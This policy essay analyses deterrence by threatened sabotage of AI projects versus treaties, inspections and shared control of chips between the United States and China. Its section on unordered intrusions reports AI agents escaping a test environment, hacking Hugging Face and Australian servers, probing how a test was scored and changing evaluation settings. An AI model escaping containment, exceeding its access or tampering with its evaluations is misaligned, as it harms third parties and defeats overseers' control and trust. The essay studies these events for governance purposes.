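RAND ran another scenario, Robot Insurgency, four times with different participants. It begins with a massive cyberattack that the US government is struggling to trace. The players advise the president, and the second turn is set about a week later. The attackers are rogue AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and which nobody now controls. RAND's report on the scenario, *Infinite Potential*, lists attribution (identifying who was responsible) as a key need because the international response depends on it.

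*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that players needed other countries' help with AI models that operated across borders, but that negotiations were too slow for the crisis. Governments also depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. Both findings suggest that states should agree on inspections, or on what a limited attack would mean, before a crisis begins.

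All the players in RAND's two scenarios were on the American side, so those exercises can't show whether a threat would restrain a rival. The games that Abecassis has watched come closer to testing that. In them, repeated sabotage slowed rival AI projects but didn't halt them.

### What a few games can show

Four runs are too few to estimate how often real governments would attack. If a fraction p of all groups of players would launch an attack, then

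chance of seeing no attack in n runs = (1 − p)^n

If p is 25%, four runs would pass without an attack 32% of the time. Even if half of all groups would attack, four runs would all be peaceful about 6% of the time. A hundred peaceful runs would be much better evidence, because the chance of that would be less than 1% if even one group in 20 would attack.

More runs would not make the game more realistic, though. A player who orders a missile strike doesn't risk losing a city. The designers also decide what the players are trying to achieve. An article in War on the Rocks describes a game in which AI models played two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. Earlier research had led the designers to expect escalation. The two sides staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they avoided it again after the designers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons. In both runs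 the AIs had set their own agendas. For a third run the designers gave Red the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms.

The designer of a MAIM game also has to choose each team's goal. An American team told to get superintelligence first will probably take more risks than one told to keep the country safe, so the number of attacks depends partly on the instructions. Games are better at showing what players lack, such as reliable attribution or a way to negotiate quickly.

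A mathematical model avoids the problem of small samples, but its results depend on the payoffs its author chooses. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. These invented payoffs, with the American result first, have the same structure:

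| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States sabotages | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China each score one point more by sabotaging, whatever the other does. Both therefore sabotage and score 1, though each would have scored 3 if neither had.

Playing repeatedly can make cooperation worthwhile, because each side can punish the other later. Suppose there is a chance d of another round after each one, and that a single act of sabotage ends cooperation for good. Then

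value of cooperating = 3 ÷ (1 − d)

value of sabotaging now = 4 + d ÷ (1 − d)

Cooperation is at least as good if d is one-third or more. Yet the RAND paper finds that repeated play worsens the rivalry, as do pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. One possible reason is that a breakthrough could end the contest, so a country that thinks its rival is about to win has little reason to count on future rounds.

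The RAND model and Abecassis's games suggest that sabotage should be common once states compete seriously for advanced AI, but the public record of 2026 shows little sign of it.

### Automated research and the missing threats

MAIM predicts that governments will begin to threaten or sabotage rival projects as those projects approach automated AI research. Delaney writes that, under this prediction, such threats or attacks would keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone if it were in the lead.

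By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies and doing a growing share of their research, but people still controlled when it did this work. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The rule shows that Anthropic's models were already useful for that research and that its managers could still delay using them.

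The companies therefore do not seem to have crossed the red line of a fully autonomous intelligence recursion, but they are much closer to it than in March 2025. They are approaching it gradually, as critics of MAIM expected, with no single step that would obviously justify an attack.

No government is publicly known to have threatened or sabotaged a rival's project because it was close to automating research. Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, but Amodei said this was to improve security and alignment (making an AI's goals match its developers' intentions) and that no incident had prompted it. Because the delay came from the company's own caution, it is evidence about how companies behave rather than about deterrence between states.

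This record counts against the claim that MAIM was already the default in 2025. If rivals were watching for automated research and ready to act, some sign of pressure should probably have appeared by now. The record counts less against the later version of the argument, in which frightened states would attack once a recursion seemed imminent. Governments may not believe it is, or they may be waiting for the fully autonomous stage and losing time in which a mild response might work.

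### Why sabotage might stay hidden

The lack of known attacks is weaker evidence than it looks. *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* (Booth and Reddie, 2026) points out that the most successful deterrent threats leave no evidence, because nothing happens. Nothing would happen either if nobody had planned to do what the threat forbids.

Covert sabotage could also have happened without becoming public. Large training runs sometimes fail for ordinary technical reasons, so a developer might not recognise a deliberate fault. A developer who did recognise it might keep quiet to avoid alarming investors or to watch what the intruder did next. The attacker would want to keep the method secret so that it could be used again. Stuxnet became public only because outside researchers found its code.

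A calculation with invented numbers shows how little the silence proves. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that some state is secretly sabotaging a rival's AI projects, and a 30% chance that such a campaign would become public within a year. After a year with no reports,

chance of a secret campaign = (0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 15%

The analyst should become only slightly more doubtful. If the chance of exposure were 90%, the same silence would reduce the estimate to about 2%. Missile strikes on a datacenter would be very hard to hide, so the public record is good evidence that the higher rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder remain unused, but much weaker evidence about the lower rungs.

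A government could also make threats secretly. But if a threat worked, companies should be visibly postponing their most ambitious projects, either by choice or because governments made them. Instead, leading companies have continued to automate more of their research, so any such threats do not seem to have had much effect so far.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The diplomatic record is easier to assess because both governments published what they had agreed. President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Officials from the two countries had discussed AI during trade talks a few days earlier, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

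Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese list of results. The seventh item, between drug enforcement and the loan of two giant pandas, sets up regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House published almost the same commitments, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions:

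| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Communication channel | for SI incidents | for AI incidents |

The American name for the dialogue is misleading because President Trump, who dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general. The dialogue is not specifically about AI far better than humans. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use Trump's term. The Chinese list still used "AI".

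Press accounts both overstated and understated the result. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* likens the channel to a nuclear hotline in its headline, but neither government's published wording on AI makes that comparison or explains who would answer a call. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports only that the two countries agreed to discuss a way to notify each other of incidents, and quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Both official texts go further and commit the two countries to establishing the channel.

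Neither text on AI contains a limit on training, a promise not to attack datacenters or a plan for inspections. Reuters reporters Holland and Brunnstrom (2026) wrote in *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives* that the meeting showcased personal diplomacy more than public breakthroughs. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that the leaders left technology competition and Taiwan unresolved. On 11 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had launched the dialogue, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

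The agreement is a small but real start on the gradual path to a treaty that Scher and colleagues describe. Direct communication is one of their early steps, but the two governments have not publicly taken the others, such as giving notice of large training runs. The channel would be just as useful under MAIM, because states that expect to sabotage each other need a way to explain that an attack is limited. So the agreement does not show that either government has chosen a treaty over deterrence.

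Xinhua reports that the two countries' armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum could matter as much as the AI channel, because military commanders would have to interpret a sudden power failure at a datacenter during a confrontation.

### Chinese warnings and American doubts

Xi said AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Mills quotes Trump as saying he intends to leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is".

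After the summit, the Chinese government called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, as Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports. A country can hold such talks without intending to slow down.

In November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a much stronger warning in an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay said that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

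The essay makes it harder to argue that Chinese officials regard loss of control as an American fantasy. But it doesn't commit China to anything, and the party has other reasons to say this, including a wish to appear more responsible than Washington. The essay also has limited bearing on Delaney's estimate. A party journal's alarm about AI escaping control makes it somewhat more likely that China's leaders will come to fear an American superintelligence, which is his first step, but such alarm could equally lead China to seek a joint halt.

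A treaty based on the danger of losing control of AI requires the American president to believe in that danger, or at least act as if he did. Judging by the public evidence from September, Trump did neither. In its list of summit results, China mentioned that the two countries were allies in the Second World War. MIRI uses that alliance as one precedent for a coalition against superintelligence, although the wartime allies already agreed on who their enemy was.

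American chip export policy has a different purpose from the treaty. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, partly to preserve its lead. In December 2025 Trump said he would let NVIDIA sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. These American decisions govern what China may buy but do not place American chips under inspection. AI chips do not appear in the Chinese list of summit results.

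Export policy could still affect whether a treaty was workable, since every chip sold to China is one more that its government might later fail to declare. But a legal sale leaves a record of the buyer that inspectors could use, while strict controls encourage smuggling and give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Records of where the chips are would matter more to a treaty than whether export policy was generous or strict.

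### Intrusions that no government ordered

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. No government ordered the attack, and OpenAI did not intend it. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents took part and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

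Hugging Face discovered the break-in but did not know who was responsible until OpenAI disclosed it days later, according to NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. Stella Biderman, head of the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, said that if the model had been Chinese, people would have considered the incident "an act of cyberwarfare".

In September, on the second day of Xi's visit, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers in June. The July break-in had already raised the prospect of hostile acts by AI systems without a political decision behind them, although the Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) argues that the Australian case was the first to do so. The Australian case also shows that a breach can take months to become public.

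Hugging Face is an American company and Australia is an American ally, so neither case was likely to cause a war. NonZero describes a more dangerous sequence. Someone uses a hacking agent to shut down part of the American power grid, influential commentators blame China on circumstantial evidence, and the president orders retaliation in kind. China then responds, and the conflict escalates from cyberattacks to missile strikes.

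Shashank Joshi of *The Economist* replied that the United States probably wouldn't wrongly blame China for an attack of this kind, and that cyber retaliation has generally stayed limited. NonZero answers that this assumes competent intelligence agencies and a president who listens to them. Joshi has the stronger argument about past incidents, but most of those happened before AI agents could carry out sophisticated intrusions alone. That ability changes what investigators can infer from the quality of an attack.

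Suppose that a rival state is behind 20% of serious intrusions into AI companies, and that 80% of its attacks look highly sophisticated. These figures are invented. If only 5% of other intrusions look that way, then

chance that a sophisticated attack came from the rival = (0.2 × 0.8) ÷ (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 80%

If AI agents raise the 5% to 40%, the chance falls to 33%. Officials who still treated sophistication as the sign of a foreign government would then be wrong twice as often as right.

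MAIM makes such mistakes more dangerous because an accident may look much like covert sabotage, the second rung of its ladder. OpenAI said that during the same July episode, some agents ran commands on its own research computers and changed evaluation settings. If OpenAI had found the changes before it knew their cause, and everyone expected China to sabotage American projects, China would have been an obvious suspect. Sabotage may deter even if the victim never learns who did it, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but a victim who guesses wrong may retaliate against a country that did nothing.

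The MIRI draft handles this somewhat better because it requires a state that attacks an AI project to publish a statement identifying the target. An unclaimed intrusion would therefore not look like lawful enforcement, though it could still be the work of a state breaking the rules.

The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to establish would be most useful in this situation. An American official could use it to tell China that an escaped agent, not the government, was inside a Chinese network. The American government would first have to know this, and in the European exercises governments depended on what developers chose to tell them. China would also have to believe the explanation. A government that had ordered the intrusion would have reason to call it an accident, so an honest government might have to hand over records of the agent's instructions and actions, including some that its companies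 would rather keep secret.

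## Designs that join threatened sabotage to a treaty

Several proposals would have states rely on both threats of sabotage and inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja start with threats and expect inspections to follow. MIRI starts with a treaty and uses threats to enforce it. A more ambitious plan, the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, would put most of the world's AI chips under an international organisation and give member states several ways to switch the chips off.

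### Deterrence first

MAIM can begin with espionage and threats, without a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the arrangement to "mature into a system of international verification", because governments would rather see into each other's projects than live through a race that each side treats as a national emergency. A government that fears being sabotaged by mistake has a reason to let foreign inspectors into its datacenters, even though no government likes having them there. Inspections could then replace espionage, and joint off-switches could replace hacking.

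In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader who defended MAIM suggested that states that valued being able to stop each other might agree to keep their chips together, even if better methods one day let developers train the most advanced AI on scattered chips. They would also disclose how many chips they had, where the chips were and what they were used for. The reader thought a state could impose some conditions alone, for example by threatening to attack any large underground datacenter, but would need its rival's consent for others.

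By that stage MAIM would include most of the chip consolidation in the MIRI draft. It is less clear how states would reach that stage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose no institution or timetable, and governments used to mutual sabotage might just continue it. States are also most likely to attack by mistake before inspections begin, when they have only threats and spies.

### Treaty first

MIRI would reverse the order. A common objection to its treaty is that cautious countries would stop while reckless ones carried on. In an essay on incomplete adoption, MIRI answers that a coalition can succeed without every country if it controls the supply of chips. Countries outside the coalition would find it extremely hard to make their own, and their existing chips would wear out or become obsolete.

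The coalition would also attract members by letting them use its computing clusters for beneficial work and by having richer members help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Non-members would face trade restrictions, including bans on importing their AI services, since companies that ignored the safety rules could otherwise undercut those that followed them. Researchers who moved abroad to continue forbidden work would risk arrest, but the coalition would fund safer jobs for those who stayed.

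If all this fails, the draft's Protective Actions allow members to disrupt a project even in a country that never joined. MIRI cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. North Korea built nuclear weapons anyway, so the precedents are better evidence that states will put pressure on a violator than that the pressure will work.

MIRI also describes how the arrangement could collapse. A state may rush to build a superintelligence if it thinks it can finish before anyone stops it. Other members would probably try to sabotage the project, but those with chips of their own might doubt that sabotage would work and start racing too. The law-abiding members, as well as the violator, therefore have to believe the threat. If the coalition could delay a violator by only a few months, it might lose its other members in that time.

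### Shared control

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy would build the treaty and the threats together. It would create an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources, which would gather most of the chips for advanced AI into a few monitored sites, starting with the largest existing ones. The organisation would supervise the development of new AIs there, and nobody could do AI research above a certain amount of computation elsewhere. States would use the resulting AIs for approved purposes, and monitors would watch everything the AIs exchanged with the outside world. Quotas would gradually share out computing power by population and need, which a purely American and Chinese arrangement is unlikely to do.

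The model for its government is the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel of France, West Germany and four neighbours under a common authority. That authority began work in August 1952, 27 months after France announced the idea. The AI organisation would likewise have a strong executive, which member governments could check and a parliament could dismiss. The organisation could use advanced AI only for a few purposes, chiefly to make AI safer and to develop defences. A large enough minority of members could order a pause in development even if the executive objected.

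A member that broke the rules would lose access to the best models, then to all advanced models, and finally to computing power. Each step would require a larger majority. If the organisation failed to act, or had become the danger, perhaps 30% of the members could together switch off the chips remotely. As a last resort, any state with the necessary weapons could attack the sites, which would be far from cities for this reason.

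This design resembles the 1946 plan more closely than the others, because an international body would run the dangerous work. It also avoids a weakness of the MIRI draft, in which the United States and China can each block an inspection. But it would require much more of both countries, especially the United States, whose companies own most of the chips. The 30% rule would stop a few powerful members from protecting a dangerous project. But if hospitals and banks depended on the organisation's AIs, a bloc with 30% of the votes could threaten to shut those AIs down for reasons unrelated to safety.

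The strategy's author hopes France, Britain and other European countries will take the lead. They would strengthen their nuclear deterrents and announce, in deliberately vague terms, which AI projects they might act against. The author calls this "coercive cooperation" and is unsure whether it would do more good than harm.

### A coalition of middle powers

Under another proposal, middle powers could start an agreement without either superpower. These are countries with significant wealth or armed forces but little chance of building superintelligence first. The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would verify each other's compliance with rules like MIRI's, stop selling AI hardware to non-members, and restrict imports of non-members' AI services.

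The penalties would become harsher as a country outside the coalition moved closer to superintelligence, from targeted sanctions to a broad embargo and then complete economic isolation. In an extreme case, members would treat the research as an armed attack and claim the right of self-defence. All members would impose each penalty at the same time, so that the target could not retaliate against just one of them. The proposers hope that one superpower would eventually join because doing so would isolate the other.

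The United States could instead put pressure on the members one by one. A government that expected to have superintelligence within five years might also accept enormous economic losses to get it. The proposers would consider heavy penalties for members that defect, but they acknowledge that the coalition would hold only if its leaders believed even an ally's superintelligence could end their countries' independence. The plan seems more useful for starting a treaty early than for stopping a race near its end.

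### Threats that depend on inspections

Abecassis of MIRI calls MAIM circular because states would use threats to win inspections but may need inspections to know when to carry out those threats. The only solution he sees is to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or targets unrelated to AI, until the rival admits inspectors. He considers this unprecedented, expects states to resist it as blackmail, and warns that any information gained this way would need very careful checking.

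Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can start with espionage and approximate red lines, and become more precise as states learn more. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A better answer comes from Abecassis's own suggestion that states draw their red lines at the production and concentration of chips. A rival can see a datacenter with 100,000 chips by satellite, and it knows whether the owner has let its inspectors in. It could therefore impose the first penalty when the owner refuses an inspection, without needing to know what was happening inside.

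Inspections would then make any later threat more accurate. Suppose spies raise 67 alarms about possible attempts at an intelligence recursion, of which only 18 are correct. Inspectors visit all 67 sites. They wrongly clear 5% of the real attempts and wrongly condemn 10% of the harmless projects:

0.95 × 18 ≈ 17 correct findings

0.10 × 49 ≈ 5 mistaken findings

In this invented example, inspection reduces the share of alarms that are mistaken from nearly three-quarters to less than a quarter. This illustrates why a state should respond to an alarm by asking for an inspection, and respond mildly if it is refused. Governments can have innocent reasons to keep foreigners out, such as military secrets, so bombing every site where inspection was refused would again risk attacks over mistaken alarms. Inspection also works only for datacenters that outsiders can find.

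### Inspection records as target lists

The information used to inspect chips under a treaty could also be used to choose which sites to bomb. Under the MIRI draft, each country's register gives the location, type and number of the chips in every cluster, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. The United States and China would see all of it. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because a country has less reason to violate the treaty if it expects others to disable its chips.

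A government may leave chips off the register because it fears attack. Iran may be keeping inspectors out of its bombed nuclear sites partly for this reason. The best reply is that rivals already know where the biggest datacenters are. Scher and colleagues also cite the START treaty of 1991, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other the coordinates of their long-range nuclear weapons, even though these could be used for targeting.

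The precedent is weaker than it looks, because each country also had missile submarines that the other could not find at sea, so losing its silos would not have disarmed it. But a country that declared all its AI chips would have no hidden reserve, and keeping one would break the agreement. The register would also reveal medium-sized clusters, of perhaps 1,000 chips, that foreign intelligence services might otherwise miss. Countries other than the United States and China would have particular reason to worry, because the draft does not promise them the same complete access to everyone else's records.

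Negotiators could reduce the danger by limiting what inspectors record. To check a declaration, inspectors need to count the chips and see what they are used for. They have much less need for a permanent record of the weak points in a site's power and cooling systems, which would help a saboteur more than serial numbers would.

### Seizing a declared datacenter

Consolidation also gives a government a ready-made facility to seize. Suppose one expels the inspectors from a datacenter with 100,000 H100-equivalents and starts a forbidden training run. If the chips run at 40% of their peak speed, they perform

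100,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 4.0 × 10^19 FLOP per second

or about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP a day. The run passes the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in seven hours. This is less alarming than it sounds, because developers passed that limit years ago without producing a superintelligence. Much larger runs are the real danger:

| H100-equivalents seized | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Time to reach 10^27 FLOP |
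|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 293 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 293 days |
| 1,500,000 (the size of Colossus 2) | 2 days | 20 days |

Nobody knows how much computation it would take to build a superintelligence, and a government that improved an existing model might need far less than one that started from scratch.

As in the 1946 plan, other states have to detect the violation and respond before the breakout is complete. They would learn of an open seizure at once, when the inspectors were expelled, but secret misuse would take longer to establish. The MIRI draft's deadlines for answering a complaint and then opening the site total six days. If the inspection and the argument about it took ten more days, the other members would have 13 of the 29 days left to act. At a site the size of Colossus 2, the run to 10^26 FLOP would be over before the accused had to answer the complaint.

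The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on the size of a site:

largest safe site, in H100-equivalents = dangerous number of FLOP ÷ (3.4 × 10^19 × days needed to respond)

If 10^26 FLOP is dangerous and a response takes 30 days, no site should have more than about 98,000 H100-equivalents. If the danger begins at 10^27 FLOP, the limit is ten times higher, but still below the size of Colossus 2. If better methods cut the computation needed to a third each year, the limit also falls to a third each year.

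A single large site is easier to seize than many small ones, and its chips are already connected, but it is also much easier to attack. RAND analysts doubted that either superpower could hit hundreds of AI-related targets without nuclear weapons, but after consolidation an attacker might need to hit only a few. If each strike has a 90% chance of disabling its target, one strike on a single site would probably stop all 100,000 chips, and the attacker could try again if that strike failed. If the same chips were spread across 100 buildings, one strike on each would still leave about ten buildings working. The government might then connect the 10,000 surviving chips and finish the 10^26 run in 293 days.

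Consolidation therefore helps the defenders of an agreement more than the violator, as long as no site is large enough to finish a dangerous run before anyone responds. Several medium-sized sites in each major country would be safer than a single giant site. The MIRI draft lets the technical body demand fewer sites but sets no maximum size for each, so it allows the giant sites that leave the least warning.

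Scher and colleagues accept that breakout time may be too short if AI chips still exist. Getting rid of the chips and the factories that make them could extend it to a decade or more, but people would lose the use of today's AI. The slow cables that the draft would use to prevent training are a less drastic safeguard, since a government would have to rewire the site before starting a large run. The draft does not require sites to be far from cities, because Scher and colleagues expect that attackers could usually shut down a datacenter without much other damage.

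### Exposure to attack without exposure to theft

As Barnett and Scher pointed out, MAIM needs AI projects that keep out thieves but remain open to sabotage by rival states. Hendrycks and Khoja cite the "remarkably lax" security at most AI laboratories as evidence that such sabotage would work, but better protection against theft also makes sabotage by hacking harder.

The best solution is to protect the model from theft while leaving the datacenter open to attack. For example, a company can encrypt a model's weights and restrict who may copy them, but keep its datacenter above ground with a power supply that a rival could cut. The research group Forethought mentions a similar idea in discussing how middle powers could hold the United States to a deal. The United States would put its datacenters somewhere easy to attack, such as in space. A thief would have trouble getting into an orbiting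 datacenter, but a country with anti-satellite missiles could destroy it.

Strong computer security would, however, rule out milder forms of sabotage, leaving mainly attacks on power supplies and buildings. A joint off-switch could provide a milder alternative, because it stops the chips without giving anyone access to the model. The switch would attract hackers, so no single state should be able to operate it. If 20 members each held a key and any six could shut down a site, in line with the 30% rule, a hacker would have to steal keys from six governments. Engineers would also have to prevent the owner from secretly disconnecting the switch, which may be the harder problem.

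### Slow joint progress or a permanent brake

Supporters of deterrence and supporters of a treaty disagree about what should happen once the race has stopped. Hendrycks and colleagues would allow AI to keep improving as long as nobody made a bid for dominance. An article from Lawfare, a website on national security law, makes a similar case for a truce, arguing that if the United States and China cooperate so that both get transformative AI at about the same time, neither upsets the balance of power. MIRI wants development to stop, possibly for decades.

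Equal progress does little about the danger of losing control. If each of two similar projects has an independent 10% chance of escaping its makers, then

chance that at least one escapes = 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

A single shared project would keep the figure at 10%, other things being equal, which is a point in favour of the Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy. *Against racing to AGI* also warns that states deterring each other for years may train their AIs to prevail over an adversary, which could encourage the AIs to seek power. But the paper notes that countries would probably train AIs to favour their own interests anyway, so deterrence might not make this much worse.

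The two groups disagree less about the distant future. Hendrycks and colleagues would eventually allow a carefully supervised intelligence recursion. Scher and colleagues would consider lifting their ban after alignment researchers had many years of success, and one possible condition is a globally monitored project to develop advanced AI. Both groups could start with the same chip register and inspectors, and argue later about when to raise the limit.

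Under that compromise, the voting rules would determine whether development continues when states disagree. In the MIRI draft, the United States or China can veto any increase in the limit, so the halt continues if they disagree. Under MAIM, a state may continue development until someone stops it, so development continues by default. A government worried about extinction should not accept the MAIM rule, and one that expects great benefits from AI might not accept MIRI's.

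Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, wants the United States to use the threat of throttling to get a mutual deal, and says China will reject any agreement on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. A common limit far below today's largest training runs would remove much of the American lead. That would help meet China's objection, but it would also make the limit harder to win support for in Washington.

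Both plans become less effective over time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* leaves open whether states would accept the necessary monitoring, but says that even if they did, better algorithms would probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. It suggests that steering AI towards uses that favour defenders may be more practical than limiting its abilities, but says this needs more research.

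### Whether restraint needs the threat of sabotage

Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both the United States and China. A companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, adds that limits on developing and releasing the most advanced AI can be verified and independently audited. If both claims are right, governments that understand their own interests would keep an agreement without anyone threatening their datacenters.

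*Against racing to AGI* reaches a similar conclusion by changing the payoffs in a simple game. It starts from the view of those who favour racing and corrects it in three ways: racing increases the risk of a catastrophe that harms the winner too, the winner may be unable to dominate everyone else, and cooperation has benefits of its own.

| Outcome | Payoffs according to supporters of racing | Payoffs after the corrections |
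|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 each | 5 each |
| One country races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

The middle column is a prisoner's dilemma. In the right-hand column, a country does better by holding back if the other holds back, and by racing if the other races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each on their own. An essay in Fortune (2026) also compares AI competition between the United States and China to a stag hunt.

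Restraint in a stag hunt depends on trust. If a government thinks there is a chance p that its rival will hold back, it should hold back too when

5p > 3p + 1 × (1 − p)

which means that p must be more than one-third. *Against racing to AGI* intends its numbers to show only the order of preference, so the exact threshold means little, but it shows what verification can achieve. Inspections that raise p from 20% to 60% would change the government's decision without any threat. Shlomit Wagman of the Harvard Kennedy School makes the condition explicit. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that do not require trust, because restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is constrained.

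Some governments may not accept the corrected payoffs. For one that values winning alone at 6 instead of 3, the condition becomes

5p > 6p + 1 × (1 − p), or 5p > 5p + 1

which is never true. No amount of trust would persuade this government to hold back, because it prefers victory to cooperation. A penalty of 2 for racing alone would reduce the prize to 4, and the government would then hold back if p were more than one-half. An agreement that includes such governments therefore needs penalties, though they do not have to involve sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* suggests severe economic sanctions as a starting point, while warning that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small violations.

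Another possible penalty is the end of the agreement itself. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a treaty under which states add devices to their AI chips that can prove what the chips are doing. The devices would not stop a violator, but if one state broke the rules or refused to provide proof, the others would retaliate, probably by ending their own compliance, and everyone would be less safe. That prospect should deter a government that expects a long contest, but it is much less likely to deter one that expects to win within a month.

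Sanctions have the same weakness. They take months or years to hurt, whereas the seized datacenter above reached 10^26 FLOP in 29 days, and a country with a working superintelligence might no longer care about its trade. Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes a public, widely supported statement that anyone who breaks an agreement on superintelligence should lose more than they gained. The superintelligence itself would carry out the punishment. If it shared ordinary human values, it would understand that its makers had cheated and could refuse to reward them, and its makers would have been foolish to build one that didn't share those values.

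An AI that simply obeys its makers poses a difficulty for this proposal. Manheim thinks such a system would be disastrous for its makers too, because it would have no regard for promises and nobody could trust it. A government planning to cheat might disagree, since it would want an obedient superintelligence. It could also try to train the AI to ignore the statement. Manheim writes that wide agreement against treachery "completely changes the game", but he concludes more cautiously that it would shift incentives at least marginally. The cautious claim is probably right, since even a small chance of being punished by one's own AI is a reason to hesitate. The statement would also take very little effort to make.

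*Against racing to AGI* considers cooperation promising in almost any circumstances and is undecided about deterrence. It suggests the two might help each other, because deterrence could provide more time and cooperation could make better use of it. But it warns that too much hostility would make cooperation impossible, which is a reason to keep threats in the background as long as verification and economic penalties are working.

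These milder methods do not cover a sudden breakout, when someone has to be able to stop the chips within days or weeks. A reliable joint off-switch or chips that enforce the rules themselves could do that, but neither is ready for use against a determined government. Until one is, the remaining option is to cut the power or destroy the site. States with the necessary weapons could do this whether or not a treaty mentioned it, but including it in a treaty could let them agree in advance on what would justify an attack and when it would have to end.
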